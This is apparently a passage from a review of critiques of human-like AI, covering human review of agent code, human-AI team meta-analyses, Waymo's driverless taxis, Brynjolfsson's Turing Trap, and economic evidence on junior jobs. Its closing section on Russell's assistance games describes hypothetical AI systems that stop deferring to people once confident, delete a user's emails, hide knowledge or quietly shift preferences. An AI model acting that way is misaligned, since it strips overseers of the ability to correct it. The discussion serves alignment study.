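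Human review hasn't declined everywhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Another person reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests without detectable AI use, the same share as before coding agents came into use. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. Among people who ran fleets of agents, the rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent. Their work was already reviewed less than other people's in early 2024, so the agents explain only part of the difference.

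*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61 per cent of 33,596 pull requests written by agents in popular public projects. Maintainers may have read some of these without leaving a comment. Agents wrote 72 per cent of the comments that were recorded.

### People, machines and the two together

People can also do worse than a machine alone when they have time to consider every decision. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. The analysis used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores vary.

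Combinations of people and AI outperformed people working alone, with a medium to large effect size of 0.64. They did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54.

One research team's tests, which used the same design for different tasks, show the pattern clearly:

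| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

In over 95 per cent of the human-AI combinations that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. They suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to ignore bad advice, while people who are worse than the AI overrule it at the wrong times. Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer, made no significant difference on average.

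The experiments mostly predate modern chatbots, so the same researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. Human-AI combinations again beat people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of the two, by 0.35. Only 171 of the results allowed the second comparison. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage, so the numbers may contain undetected errors. The pattern's match with the earlier analysis is reassuring because the two drew on almost entirely different studies.

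Shneiderman claimed that combining high automation with high human control would dramatically increase human performance. These studies support him when the comparison is with a person working without AI. But giving a person the final say often produces worse results than the AI alone, and this will happen more often as AI improves. Neither analysis tested interfaces built to his principles, and better designs might improve the results.

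Dividing up the work may be one such design. A lift, for example, divides it completely, since the passenger picks the floor and doesn't control the motor. In most of the 2024 experiments on decisions, the person and the AI both worked on the same question. Only three experiments gave them separate parts of a task in advance. The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI divided the work, but the comparison was exploratory and can't show that the division caused the improvement.

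We may want a person to make a decision for reasons other than accuracy. The parents in Jordan's ultrasound story had to live with the consequences of an amniocentesis, and most people would want them to decide even if a machine could predict which choice they would regret less. This is a good argument for human control, but it accepts that control sometimes reduces performance, whereas Shneiderman hoped to have both.

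### Driverless cars

Cars are a prominent test of Shneiderman's view that automation and human control can both be high. In 2020 he called the idea of passengers reading or sleeping while the car drove "seductive", and thought it might overstate what was possible in the next decade. His target date for safe self-driving cars with high human control was 2040.

Passengers in some cities can already ride in driverless taxis. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Unlike human drivers, the cars work only in certain areas, but Shneiderman was too pessimistic about how soon people would be able to use them.

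Waymo's published figures suggest that its cars are also safer than average drivers. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* gives the company's rates for 68.6 million miles in the Phoenix area up to December 2025. Per million miles, its cars had 0.58 crashes with injuries, compared with an estimated 1.98 for human drivers, or about 40 crashes instead of 136 over the whole distance. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the rates were 0.01 and 0.10, or roughly one crash instead of seven. This second difference is much less certain because it is based on so few crashes.

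Across all its cities, Waymo claimed 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries over 127 million miles, and CarScoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports a later claim of 95 per cent. Critics accuse the company of choosing favourable data. Perez (2026), in *What experts say about LA's autonomous cars and their safety record*, describes the record as improving, with caveats. The figures are of limited use for assessing Shneiderman's argument because they compare Waymo's cars with average drivers. He would want a comparison with attentive people in cars that have collision avoidance and other safety features.

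People still play a small part in the service. In February 2026 Waymo disclosed that about 70 remote staff were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. According to Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi*, the staff work from Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. They respond to requests from the cars, for example about a blocked lane, and the car's software can use or reject their advice. Waymo hasn't said how often the cars request help.

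These offices only partly resemble the regional centres Shneiderman imagined, which would manage traffic as a whole. The passenger chooses the destination, and nobody approves individual manoeuvres. The company can restrict the whole fleet, as it did in May 2026 when it paused freeway rides because of problems around construction sites. People therefore still set the aims and can stop the service, but they have given up control over the driving.

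Shneiderman was right that construction zones and directions from the police, both on his 2020 list of special cases, would be hard. Rivers (2026) reported on 30 November 2026, in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Remote staff who wait for a car to request help may be little help with such errors, since mistaking a closed lane for an open one would not trigger a request.

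Shneiderman's forecast is for 2040, and regulators or accidents may still push companies towards more human control. So far, driverless cars have a good safety record with much less human control than he thought they needed. Jordan argued that a coordinated system, something like air-traffic control, would work better, and Hubbard's figures give his argument some support. Nearly half the miles Waymo drives in California are without a passenger, and empty cars add to traffic even when they drive safely.

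### Whether a computer can be a teammate

Unlike ordinary tools, Waymo's cars request advice from people and may reject it. Researchers in human–autonomy teaming, who study how people can work with machines that act on their own initiative, think this behaviour calls for a different model. Besides worrying about responsibility, Shneiderman thought treating computers as teammates distracts designers from what computers do best.

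Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, replies that it makes sense to treat washing machines and lifts as tools because they follow fixed rules and wait for instructions. But an AI system may start an action itself, adapt to circumstances its designers didn't foresee, and monitor the user's state as the user monitors it. A designer who thinks only about how a person operates a tool may neglect this two-way relationship. Designers of conventional machines divide the work between person and machine in advance, but Xu wants the division to change during the work as each side's strengths become useful.

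For example, a driver-assistance system might detect that the driver is drowsy and take over the steering, then hand it back after the driver has rested. The system needs some estimate of the driver's condition, and the driver needs to know what the system is doing and when it will hand back control. Bainbridge had made part of this argument in 1983, when she wrote that giving people and machines the tasks each does best was no longer enough, because it ignored how the two would work together and how people would keep their skills.

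Xu accepts Shneiderman's concern and agrees that talk of teams could lead to a loss of human control. But he argues that a team can have a leader. If people keep the final say, the machine can collaborate without having equal authority or sharing the blame. He also concedes that current AI is not yet an effective collaborator, but expects it to improve. Serafini and colleagues similarly define human-centered agents as ones that collaborate with people who can always interrupt them.

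These concessions remove much of the disagreement. Both sides want people to answer for what machines do, and Shneiderman doesn't object to software that acts on its own in small ways, such as correcting spelling. The Waymo case also shows that responsibility needn't depend on the model, since the company had to recall its cars even though their software can override the remote staff.

Xu insists that humans make the final decisions, but the experiments on combinations found losses under that arrangement when the AI was better at the task. A team leader who is the weakest member at a particular job should usually delegate it. Xu could reply that a leader may delegate the decision and keep the right to take it back. The leader would then have to notice when to take it back, and Bainbridge thought people did this badly.

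The two sides still differ over how the word "teammate" affects people. Shneiderman expects it to encourage misplaced trust, as he thinks the name "Autopilot" did, while Xu expects the idea of collaboration to produce better designs. Researchers could test Shneiderman's prediction by giving two groups the same system, describing it as a tool to one and a teammate to the other, and counting how many of its errors each group caught.

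## The economic and political case against human-like AI

Xu and Shneiderman disagree about how people should work with machines, but both assume that people will still have work to do. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) feared that people whose employers no longer needed them would lose political power as well as income.

Brynjolfsson's "The Turing Trap" is about human-like AI (HLAI), meaning AI built to match human abilities. He avoids the phrase "human-level" because intelligence has many dimensions. A pocket calculator from the 1970s multiplies better than any person, and a chimpanzee has a better short-term memory. The title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 test, which a machine passes if nobody can tell its answers from a person's. Brynjolfsson expects great benefits from HLAI, including more wealth, more leisure and a better understanding of the human mind, but he thinks too much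 effort goes into it compared with AI that lets people do new things.

### From lost jobs to lost power

The argument has four steps:

1. As AI comes to match human abilities, employers can use it in place of workers.
2. Workers whom a machine can replace lose bargaining power, and more of the income goes to whoever controls the machines.
3. Concentrated wealth brings concentrated political power.
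4. People who have lost both kinds of power can't change the arrangement.

In what Brynjolfsson calls the Turing Trap, people depend on those who control the technology and have little power to bargain with them. They need not be poor, since a fully automated economy could in principle pay everyone a generous income, but the people in control could later decide to reduce or stop the payments.

The second step draws on the theory of incomplete contracts, in which owning something that others need gives a person bargaining power. In a simple example, a worker could earn 10 elsewhere and an employer owns a machine. If they can't agree, the employer runs the machine alone and the worker takes the other job. If they agree, each gets half of the extra value the agreement creates.

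| | Machine that replaces | Machine that augments |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the machine alone | 90 | 20 |
| Output of worker and machine together | 100 | 150 |
| Gain from agreeing | 100 − 90 − 10 = 0 | 150 − 20 − 10 = 120 |
| Worker gets | 10 | 10 + 60 = 70 |
| Employer gets | 90 | 20 + 60 = 80 |

The worker earns seven times as much with the augmenting machine, but the employer earns more with the replacing machine, even though it produces a third less. If *T* is the joint output, *M* the output of the machine alone and *o* the worker's outside income, the employer gets ½(*T* + *M* − *o*). Raising *M* therefore increases the employer's income as much as raising *T* does, because a machine that can produce more without the worker weakens the worker's bargaining position. Employers may then choose automation even when augmentation would produce more, which supports Brynjolfsson's view that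 markets automate too much.

The same calculation shows that augmentation alone doesn't guarantee good pay. If someone equally skilled would work with the augmenting machine for 15, the employer could keep 135 without the original worker. An agreement with the original worker would then add only 5, and that worker would get 12.50. A machine that makes people more productive raises their pay much only if they are hard to replace with other people.

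Brynjolfsson thinks workers have been hard to replace because much useful knowledge exists only in their heads. Nobody can know everything needed to run even a medium-sized business, and no contract can transfer one person's knowledge to another. But digital knowledge is easy to own and copy. If only one mechanic understands why a factory's pumps fail, she can ask for a raise, but her position weakens once the company has recorded enough of her repairs to train a program.

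In "The Turing Trap" (2022), Erik Brynjolfsson accepts that technology has mostly raised wages in the past. Median wages have grown more than tenfold since 1820, largely because machines such as bulldozers made an hour of work more valuable. Jet engines let each pilot carry far more passengers, yet airlines hired more pilots because demand for flights grew so much. But over the forty years before he wrote, average real wages fell for Americans with only a high school education, and he considers changes in technology the largest single cause.

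Brynjolfsson supports the political steps less well. He compares AI with free trade, which economists recommended on the understanding that governments would compensate the workers who lost from it. The winners gained power and didn't honor that understanding. This fits the third step better than the fourth, because the losers' anger helped bring in tariffs. Votes give people some power even if no employer needs them, as with pensioners in many democracies. For people to be trapped, concentrated wealth would have to weaken their votes as well, and Brynjolfsson doesn't say how much concentration that would take.

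### Why markets might automate too much

Brynjolfsson argues that companies won't necessarily choose augmentation, even if it creates more value, because markets can't be relied on when an innovation changes what an economy can produce or when a decision harms people who have no part in it. A layoff, for example, can harm a whole town, and he lists alcoholism, crime and opioid abuse among the costs that the employer never has to pay. He also describes three groups with their own reasons to prefer automation.

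Technologists have long treated matching human abilities as a challenge. Philosophers listed things they said no machine would ever do, such as playing master-level chess or climbing stairs, and engineers set out to prove them wrong. Copying a human ability is also a convenient project for a graduate student, because the people who have it prove that the task is possible.

Executives can replace a person with a machine at one task, leave everything else alone and measure the saving. Labour is almost every company's largest cost, and many investors like businesses that can grow without hiring. Brynjolfsson thinks replacing workers task by task makes executives miss larger gains. Jeff Bezos's Amazon, for example, changed how people find and buy books by offering a far larger selection and reviews from other readers, whereas putting robot cashiers in existing bookshops would have cut costs only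 a little. In an interview reported in Business Today's *The AI hiring crisis*, Brynjolfsson said many executives still judge AI by workforce cuts because those savings are easy to measure.

Policy-makers tax work more heavily than capital. In 2021 the top US federal rate was 37 per cent on income from work and 20 per cent on long-term capital gains. Investors could also delay paying capital gains tax until they sold an asset, and heirs could avoid it on gains made before they inherited the asset. Brynjolfsson imagines two companies that each use AI to make a $1 billion profit, one with a thousand employees and the other with none. The government collects far less from the second company because there are no wages to tax.

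That comparison shows what a government loses from automation, but it doesn't explain why a company would automate, since the owners make the same profit either way. Taxes that raise the cost of hiring create the incentive. Suppose a payroll tax adds 15 per cent to wages and nothing to the price of machines. A worker paid $50,000 then costs the employer $57,500, so the employer saves money by using a machine that does the same work for $55,000 a year, even though the worker would be cheaper without the tax.

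Brynjolfsson's best-known argument is that automation alone can achieve only so much. He imagines that Daedalus, the inventor of Greek legend, built machines 3,500 years ago that did all his fellow Greeks' work, including herding sheep, making pots and chanting over the sick. The Greeks would have had unlimited leisure and all the pottery they wanted, but no antibiotics or aeroplanes. Most of the economic value added since then came from new goods and services. By one estimate he cites, 60 per cent of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

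The thought experiment is an effective argument against machines that can do only a fixed list of existing tasks. As with Jordan's artificial chemist, a machine with every human ability might discover antibiotics itself. Even a machine that could only make pots and tend sheep would have freed the Greeks to study medicine, so automation may lead to new goods indirectly.

In 2022, Brynjolfsson could argue that machines were far from replacing whole jobs, though this argument weakens as machines improve. He and two colleagues had examined 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task. A program might read mammograms better than a radiologist, but the radiologist's job included 26 other tasks, such as comforting a worried patient.

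### Whether anyone can steer innovation

A program that drafts contracts might let a newly qualified lawyer do work that used to require ten years' experience. It augments the new lawyer but competes with the experienced one. Even the new lawyer may not benefit for long, because many other beginners can now do the same work and the employer can choose among them. Whether the program augments or replaces people therefore depends on which people are considered.

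Brynjolfsson concedes that most technologies both automate and augment human work to some extent, that the outcome depends heavily on how companies use them, and that officials are unlikely to be able to identify the augmenting ones in advance. He therefore proposes broad incentives instead of rules for particular technologies. Governments would tax income from work no more heavily than income from capital, and perhaps less. They would also pay for training, because a company that trains its staff may lose them to a competitor. Researchers would replace the Turing test with benchmarks for things that people can't do alone.

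The economist Noah Smith doubts that innovation can be steered. Brynjolfsson compares the incentives he proposes to a carbon tax, which encourages every kind of cleaner energy. The comparison partly supports Smith, because a government can measure carbon dioxide emissions but nobody knows how to measure how far a program replaces people. Cutting the tax on wages avoids this measurement problem, but it affects hiring directly and what researchers build only indirectly.

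The effect of tax reform also depends on the price of the machine. In the earlier example, abolishing the payroll tax would save the worker's job if the machine cost $55,000 a year, but if it cost $5,000, the employer would buy it with or without the tax. Tax reform would have the least effect where AI is cheapest, and those are the jobs Brynjolfsson has most reason to worry about. It may still be worthwhile, since there is little reason to subsidise machines that cost more than the people they replace.

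### "How AI Fails Us"

*How AI Fails Us* (2021), by Divya Siddarth, Acemoglu, Danielle Allen, Kate Crawford, James Evans, Jordan and Glen Weyl, criticised the same ambition on broader grounds a month before Brynjolfsson released his essay. Its forerunner was "AI is an Ideology, Not a Technology" (2020), by Weyl and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier compares AI to a religion that persuades people to build pyramids, which they think serve a god but in practice serve an elite. In the same way, translators whose work supplies the data for translation programs may think they are helping an AI, while the money goes to whoever runs the computers.

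Siddarth and colleagues called their target "actually existing AI". The phrase echoes "actually existing socialism", which people used to distinguish the Soviet system from socialist ideals. They objected to the vision that guided the leading companies, not to neural networks or reinforcement learning as tools. They looked for that vision in the companies' own statements of purpose. OpenAI, for example, wanted "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

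"How AI Fails Us" (2021) identifies three commitments in the dominant vision of AI. The first is competition with humans, which means judging machines by whether they match or beat people. The second is autonomy, which means that machines work without human input or oversight and that this is taken as proof of intelligence. The third is centralization, which means that a small group of engineers directs the money and makes the decisions.

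Siddarth and colleagues think the first two lead to the third. If researchers judge progress by what a single machine can do, they have reason to put as many resources as possible into that machine. If the machine is supposed to succeed unaided, each additional person involved makes the achievement less convincing. Their example is GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. They say Microsoft invested $1 billion in its development in a single year, through a company with about 150 employees, or nearly $7 million per employee. They estimate that the Soviet state planning agency had roughly the same ratio of investment to staff in 1975.

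Their other figures suggest a simpler cause: few organisations can keep up with the rising cost of training large models, whatever they are trying to build. They report that the computing power used to train these models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, while the capacity of chips doubled every 18 months. At those rates, the computing power used for training grew about 39-fold in the time chip capacity doubled.

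Social networks raise the same difficulty. Siddarth and colleagues praise the early ones for building on ideas about human relationships, and say that optimising algorithms became central only after the networks had grown large. So these companies became powerful with a product meant to connect people, before they relied heavily on AI. If economies of scale produce centralisation, changing the goals might not undo it. The goals can still make centralisation worse, because the hope of enormous benefits and the fear of catastrophe give people reasons to leave AI in a few trusted hands.

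The economic part of the essay relies on Acemoglu's work with Pascual Restrepo, which distinguishes displacement, when machines take over workers' tasks, from reinstatement, when technology creates new tasks for people. In the United States the two roughly balanced from 1947 to 1987, and workers' share of income held steady. Displacement then sped up, reinstatement slowed, and the share fell. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation explains 50 to 70 per cent of the rise in wage inequality over this period. Siddarth and colleagues acknowledge that this automation did not use the methods people now call AI, though they link it to an earlier generation of AI research. The figures are therefore evidence of how much automation can harm wages, but not of what language models will do.

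The essay also argues that human parity might be a particularly bad target. Suppose a worker does a task for $20 and a machine can do it for $19. Using the machine saves only $1, but the worker loses a $20 job. Improving the machine until it does the task for $5 saves another $14 without displacing anyone else. However, a machine usually has to reach human level before it can far exceed it, so the argument works best for tasks that people were never good at, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. The essay praises AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting them, because it helps medical researchers with something they couldn't do well themselves.

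Brynjolfsson's essay is mainly about who gets the income, but Siddarth and colleagues also doubt that centralised AI can work well. They regard intelligence as a property of societies more than of individuals, and point out that early humans improved their tools very slowly until they had institutions for sharing and remembering what they learned. Central planners failed in the Soviet Union because they couldn't take in all the details that people on the spot knew. They also pursued narrow targets, and a measure tends to stop being useful once people optimise for it (Goodhart's law). Siddarth and colleagues see the same fault in social media companies that maximise clicks, which are easy to count but a poor measure of whether users are satisfied.

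### Taiwan, Wikipedia and shared control

Siddarth and colleagues propose replacing the single goal with "digital plurality", a variety of technologies that complement people, let them take part in decisions and build on one another. Their most developed example is Taiwan, where civic hackers created software for public consultation and consensus-building. One of them, Audrey Tang, became the country's digital minister. According to the paper, more than half of Taiwan's 24 million people have used the resulting platforms. Thousands of residents and businesses also share readings from their own sensors, which describe the country's environment better than the centralised sensors do.

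Wikipedia is their other main example. Volunteers write and govern it, and by one estimate it accounts for nearly half the value of all Google searches, on a tiny fraction of Google's budget. They also mention eBird, where birdwatchers in almost every country have contributed more than a billion records. Its companion app identifies birds with deep learning, so the project uses AI without making autonomy the goal.

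These projects show that many people can build something valuable together, but not that such projects can compete with automation, which does different things. A consultation platform can help citizens agree on rules for taxis, but it won't lower a company's wage bill. The authors admit they have no measure of the combined value of these approaches, and argue that existing performance tables leave out what matters about them.

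Their policy proposals deal more directly with power. Communities that supply data would have a say in how developers use it and a share of any profits, which would go further than the individual payments in Jordan's markets. Companies would report how their technology affects the distribution of wealth and decision-making, alongside their environmental reports. Researchers would study how earlier technologies had affected jobs.

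Like Brynjolfsson, Siddarth and colleagues distrust promises to automate first and redistribute later. They support progressive taxes and a strong safety net, but don't find the promises credible when the companies making them do little to share power in the meantime. They also assert, without giving a calculation, that the basic incomes politicians had proposed would offset only a tiny part of a dramatic shift of income towards capital.

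### Fewer jobs for beginners

These were mostly predictions in 2021 and 2022. Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen have since looked for evidence in records from ADP, the largest provider of payroll software in the United States. Their paper *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 16 per cent relative to other occupations, after allowing for changes that affected whole firms.

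They published a revision with data up to June 2026. A summary of it, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), put the gap at 19 per cent, up from 15 per cent a year earlier on the same measure. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, employment in this age group had fallen by about 11 per cent in the more exposed occupations and grown by about 10 per cent in the rest. If the exposed occupations had grown as fast as the rest, every 100 jobs in them would have become 110, but they became 89, which is 19 per cent fewer.

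The details fit the first step of the Turing Trap fairly well. The declines are mostly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they use it more to complement workers. Employment has also fallen among young workers whose jobs depend on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, but grown among experienced workers whose jobs depend on knowledge gained through practice. This matches Brynjolfsson's idea that workers lose their advantage when their knowledge can be written down.

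The later steps have much less support. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no widespread job losses and no comparable gap for experienced workers. Base pay has hardly changed, although the second step implies that it should fall. Employers seem to be hiring fewer beginners instead of paying them less. The danger may therefore be narrower than Brynjolfsson predicted, though it could spread, since beginners who aren't hired can't become experienced workers. According to The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds*, he is now more worried about a labour market that keeps its total employment while "quietly closing the on-ramp" for young people.

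AI may not be the main cause, however. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) blames working from home. Software developers are highly exposed to both AI and remote work, while electricians are exposed to neither. Rankings of occupations by exposure to AI and by exposure to remote work have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean the same order. A study that measures only exposure to AI may therefore attribute the effects of remote work to AI.

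Lambert and Schindler used 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When they analyzed AI and remote work separately, much higher exposure to either predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When they estimated both together, the effect of remote work remained, but that of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

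Their explanation is that firms hire beginners partly as an investment. In their model, a beginner's value to the firm is

*V* = (*y* − *w* + λ*S*) / (*r* + λ + δ),

where *y* is what the beginner produces in a year after subtracting the cost of supervision, *w* is the wage, λ is the yearly rate at which beginners become senior, *S* is the value of a senior worker, *r* is the discount rate and δ is the rate at which beginners leave. Take invented figures of $40,000 for *y*, $45,000 for *w*, $100,000 for *S*, and 0.25 for both λ and the sum of *r* and δ. The beginner loses the firm $5,000 a year at first but is still worth $40,000. If remote work adds $5,000 to the cost of supervision and slower learning cuts λ to 0.15, the beginner is worth only $12,500. AI that did a beginner's routine tasks would also lower *y*, so both causes could discourage hiring in the same way.

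The timing offers some support for the remote-work explanation. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* reports that the junior share of hires in all four countries was already about 5 points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that employment of exposed young workers was then roughly back at its pre-pandemic level and fell below it only afterwards. Both can be right, because the first figure covers new hires and the second covers everyone in work. The employment gap also kept growing in 2026, after Lambert and Schindler's data end, and it remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for exposure to remote work.

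Evidence from other studies is mixed. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, notes that several researchers have found similar declines in the hiring of young, AI-exposed workers in the United States and Britain. But the economist Joshua Mask found lower earnings among new workers in occupations exposed to remote work, and no consistent harm from exposure to AI, according to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026). *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no jump in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. Unemployment figures could understate the damage, though, because a graduate who can't find work as a programmer may take a job in a shop.

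Brynjolfsson and colleagues are cautious about their results. The gap shrinks when they allow for education, some of the differences began before people widely used generative AI, and the declines are larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. AI probably explains some of the fall in junior employment, but nobody has shown how much. The size of AI's effect matters for policy because firms can learn to supervise and train people who work from home, but better management won't be enough if AI is the main cause.

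### Who controls the machines

The prediction that AI will concentrate power is harder to test than the prediction about jobs. Brynjolfsson returned to the theory with Zoë Hitzig in a National Bureau of Economic Research chapter on AI and central coordination. A supermarket chain, for example, leaves some decisions to local managers because they know what their customers want. If AI could collect and process that knowledge, head office could make the decisions itself, and the managers would lose some of their influence.

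This reasoning conflicts with part of "How AI Fails Us", in which Siddarth and colleagues expect central control to fail because the people at the centre can't know enough. If they are right, the chain that trusts its managers should outperform the one that doesn't, and competition would limit centralisation unless large firms had other advantages. The danger Brynjolfsson describes is greatest if central control works well, because a company that makes good decisions without its managers has little reason to return power to them. Better AI would therefore weaken the case that centralised systems are inefficient and strengthen the case that they are dangerous.

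Open models, which anyone can download, count against the simplest version of the prediction. The closer they come to the best closed models, the less power any single company has to decide who may use AI and at what price. Some concentration remains, because somebody still has to pay for training, and running a large model takes a lot of computing power.

Open models would not restore the worker's bargaining position either. If every employer could run the machine that replaces the worker in the earlier example, competition would force prices down, and customers would receive much of the 90 that had gone to the machine's owner. The worker could buy the product more cheaply but would still earn only 10.

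## Whether augmentation avoids the alignment problem: replies from safety researchers

The economic critics worried about who would control the machines, whereas AI safety researchers worry that nobody will. Many of these researchers work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people want. Several have argued that building assistants instead of machines that act alone would not avoid the danger, although they were seldom responding to Jordan, Shneiderman or Brynjolfsson.

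### Direct replies

Shah (2018) replied to Jordan's essay in the month it appeared, with one paragraph of summary and one of opinion in *The Alignment Newsletter #3*. Rohin Shah was then a doctoral student at Berkeley, where Jordan taught. Shah's newsletter covered new alignment research every week and had over 2,600 subscribers by May 2022, according to EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter*.

Shah worked on the risks of human-like AI, but he agreed with Jordan that the media exaggerated them. He also agreed that people would soon make progress on systems such as self-driving cars without first giving a machine human intelligence. But like some of Jordan's colleagues, he objected that an AI with human intelligence could presumably do whatever people would do to build the cars. He suggested a possible answer to this objection, that nobody might know how to give the AI all the data that people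 have. He suspected that he and Jordan really disagreed about how close human-imitative AI was, or how early to start thinking about its risks, but he couldn't tell from the essay.

"If We Succeed" and "The Turing Trap" appeared in the same 2022 issue of *Daedalus*, giving Russell a good opportunity to reply to Brynjolfsson. Russell listed inequality and the loss of human roles in the economy among the concerns about AI, but wrote that the other essays dealt with such matters admirably and moved on to his own subject. He also called briefly for a theory of how AI systems fit into society, comparable to what city planning adds to civil engineering, a position close to Jordan's. Russell doubted that the market would do the job unaided, and cited a book that Weyl, who also co-wrote "How AI Fails Us", had written with Eric Posner.

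The longest direct reply came from the blogger Scott Alexander, who answered a newspaper article by Acemoglu in 2021 and stressed that he didn't speak for the field. Other arguments apply to augmentation but had different targets. Russell developed his theory of assistance to correct the standard model of AI, and the best-known argument that tools turn into agents is older than any of the critiques.

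### An assistant with the wrong objective

Suppose a woman asks her AI assistant to get her unread emails down to zero, and it deletes them all. It acted only because she asked, and it did in a second what would have taken her all morning. By most definitions it augments her work, yet it pursued an outcome she didn't want.

Russell argued in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that a team fails if its members have different objectives, so proposing that people and AI work in teams draws attention to the alignment problem without solving it. In "If We Succeed" he used stories about genies, in which the third wish is always to undo the first two, to illustrate how badly people specify objectives.

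Brynjolfsson used the economic theory of incomplete contracts to explain why workers have bargaining power, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell and a colleague applied the same theory to alignment. As Shah summarised their paper, nobody can write a contract or a machine's objective that covers every situation. People manage with incomplete contracts because they share a sense of what society will tolerate, and an AI system would have to learn something similar.

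Russell's remedy is to leave the machine uncertain about its objective. In what he calls an assistance game, a robot has to bring about what a person wants without being told what that is at the start. It begins with a probability for each thing the person might want and revises those probabilities as it observes what the person does, requests, forbids or leaves alone. The person knows what they want and may deliberately teach the robot.

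An example with invented figures shows why such a machine would let people stop it. An assistant is considering whether to move its user to an earlier flight. It thinks there is a probability of 0.8 that the change is worth +10 to her, and a probability of 0.2 that it is worth −20, perhaps because she has a meeting that morning. Doing nothing is worth 0. Acting at once is worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4.

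If the assistant first lets her veto the change, and she knows what it is worth to her, she will stop it only in the bad case:

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

The assistant therefore gains by asking, even though its only aim is to serve her. More generally, if *U* is the unknown value of an action, the average of max(*U*, 0) is at least 0 and at least the average of *U*. Russell describes the result using an off switch, saying that a robot uncertain about a person's preferences never has a reason to stop the person from switching it off.

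The calculation depends on the person. She has to know what the action is worth, veto it exactly when it is harmful, and answer in time, and asking her must cost less than the 4 points it gains. If she makes the wrong decision with probability *ε* in either case, the value of asking falls to 8 − 12*ε*, so asking stops being worthwhile once she is wrong more than a third of the time. The margin shrinks as the machine becomes more confident:

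| Probability that the action is good | Acting at once | With an informed veto | Error rate at which asking stops helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

The more a machine learns from watching people, the less reason it has to defer to them. A machine that is 99 per cent sure should ignore anyone who makes more than two mistakes in a hundred. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer, a result safety researchers call "fully updated deference". A researcher who had spent two summers at Russell's centre raised this problem in *Thoughts on “Human-Compatible”*, a largely admiring review of the book. The reviewer allowed that this might be fine if the machine had truly learned what people want. But a machine that was confident and mistaken would also stop deferring, and the people it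 ignored could not correct it.

The machine also needs a good theory of human error. Russell points out that if it watches someone lose at chess and assumes that people always act rationally, it may conclude that the loser wanted to lose. Some early evidence suggests that machines can learn to interpret people's behavior and communicate with them. Quanta Magazine (2020) describes self-driving cars that learned to back up slightly at four-way stops to signal that a human driver should go first. Knowing what a patient wants from the rest of her life is much harder. Preferences also change, and Russell warns that a machine might quietly shift them towards whatever is easiest to satisfy. An assistant that someone consults all day would have many chances to do this.

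The reviewer worried that Russell's scheme needs a series of components to each be nearly right, and preferred a simpler design. For each possible action, the machine would predict how highly a person would rate it after long thought, then take the action with the highest predicted rating. Poor predictions would probably make the machine less useful rather than turn it against its user. A commenter objected that such a machine would have a reason to hide anything its user would rather it hadn't learned.

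Some of the disagreement between Russell and the critics is only apparent. Siddarth and colleagues wanted a plurality of technologies instead of one centrally chosen goal, and Russell doesn't propose a single goal either. He told Noema, in *Human-Compatible AI*, that nobody he knew in alignment believed in one universal set of human values to put into machines. He also reports that a machine with no information about a person's preferences will, in theory, still take "empowering" actions that give the person more options, which is very close to what Engelbart meant by augmentation. But in Russell's theory, augmentation results from giving the machine the right kind of objective, so it can't replace that step.

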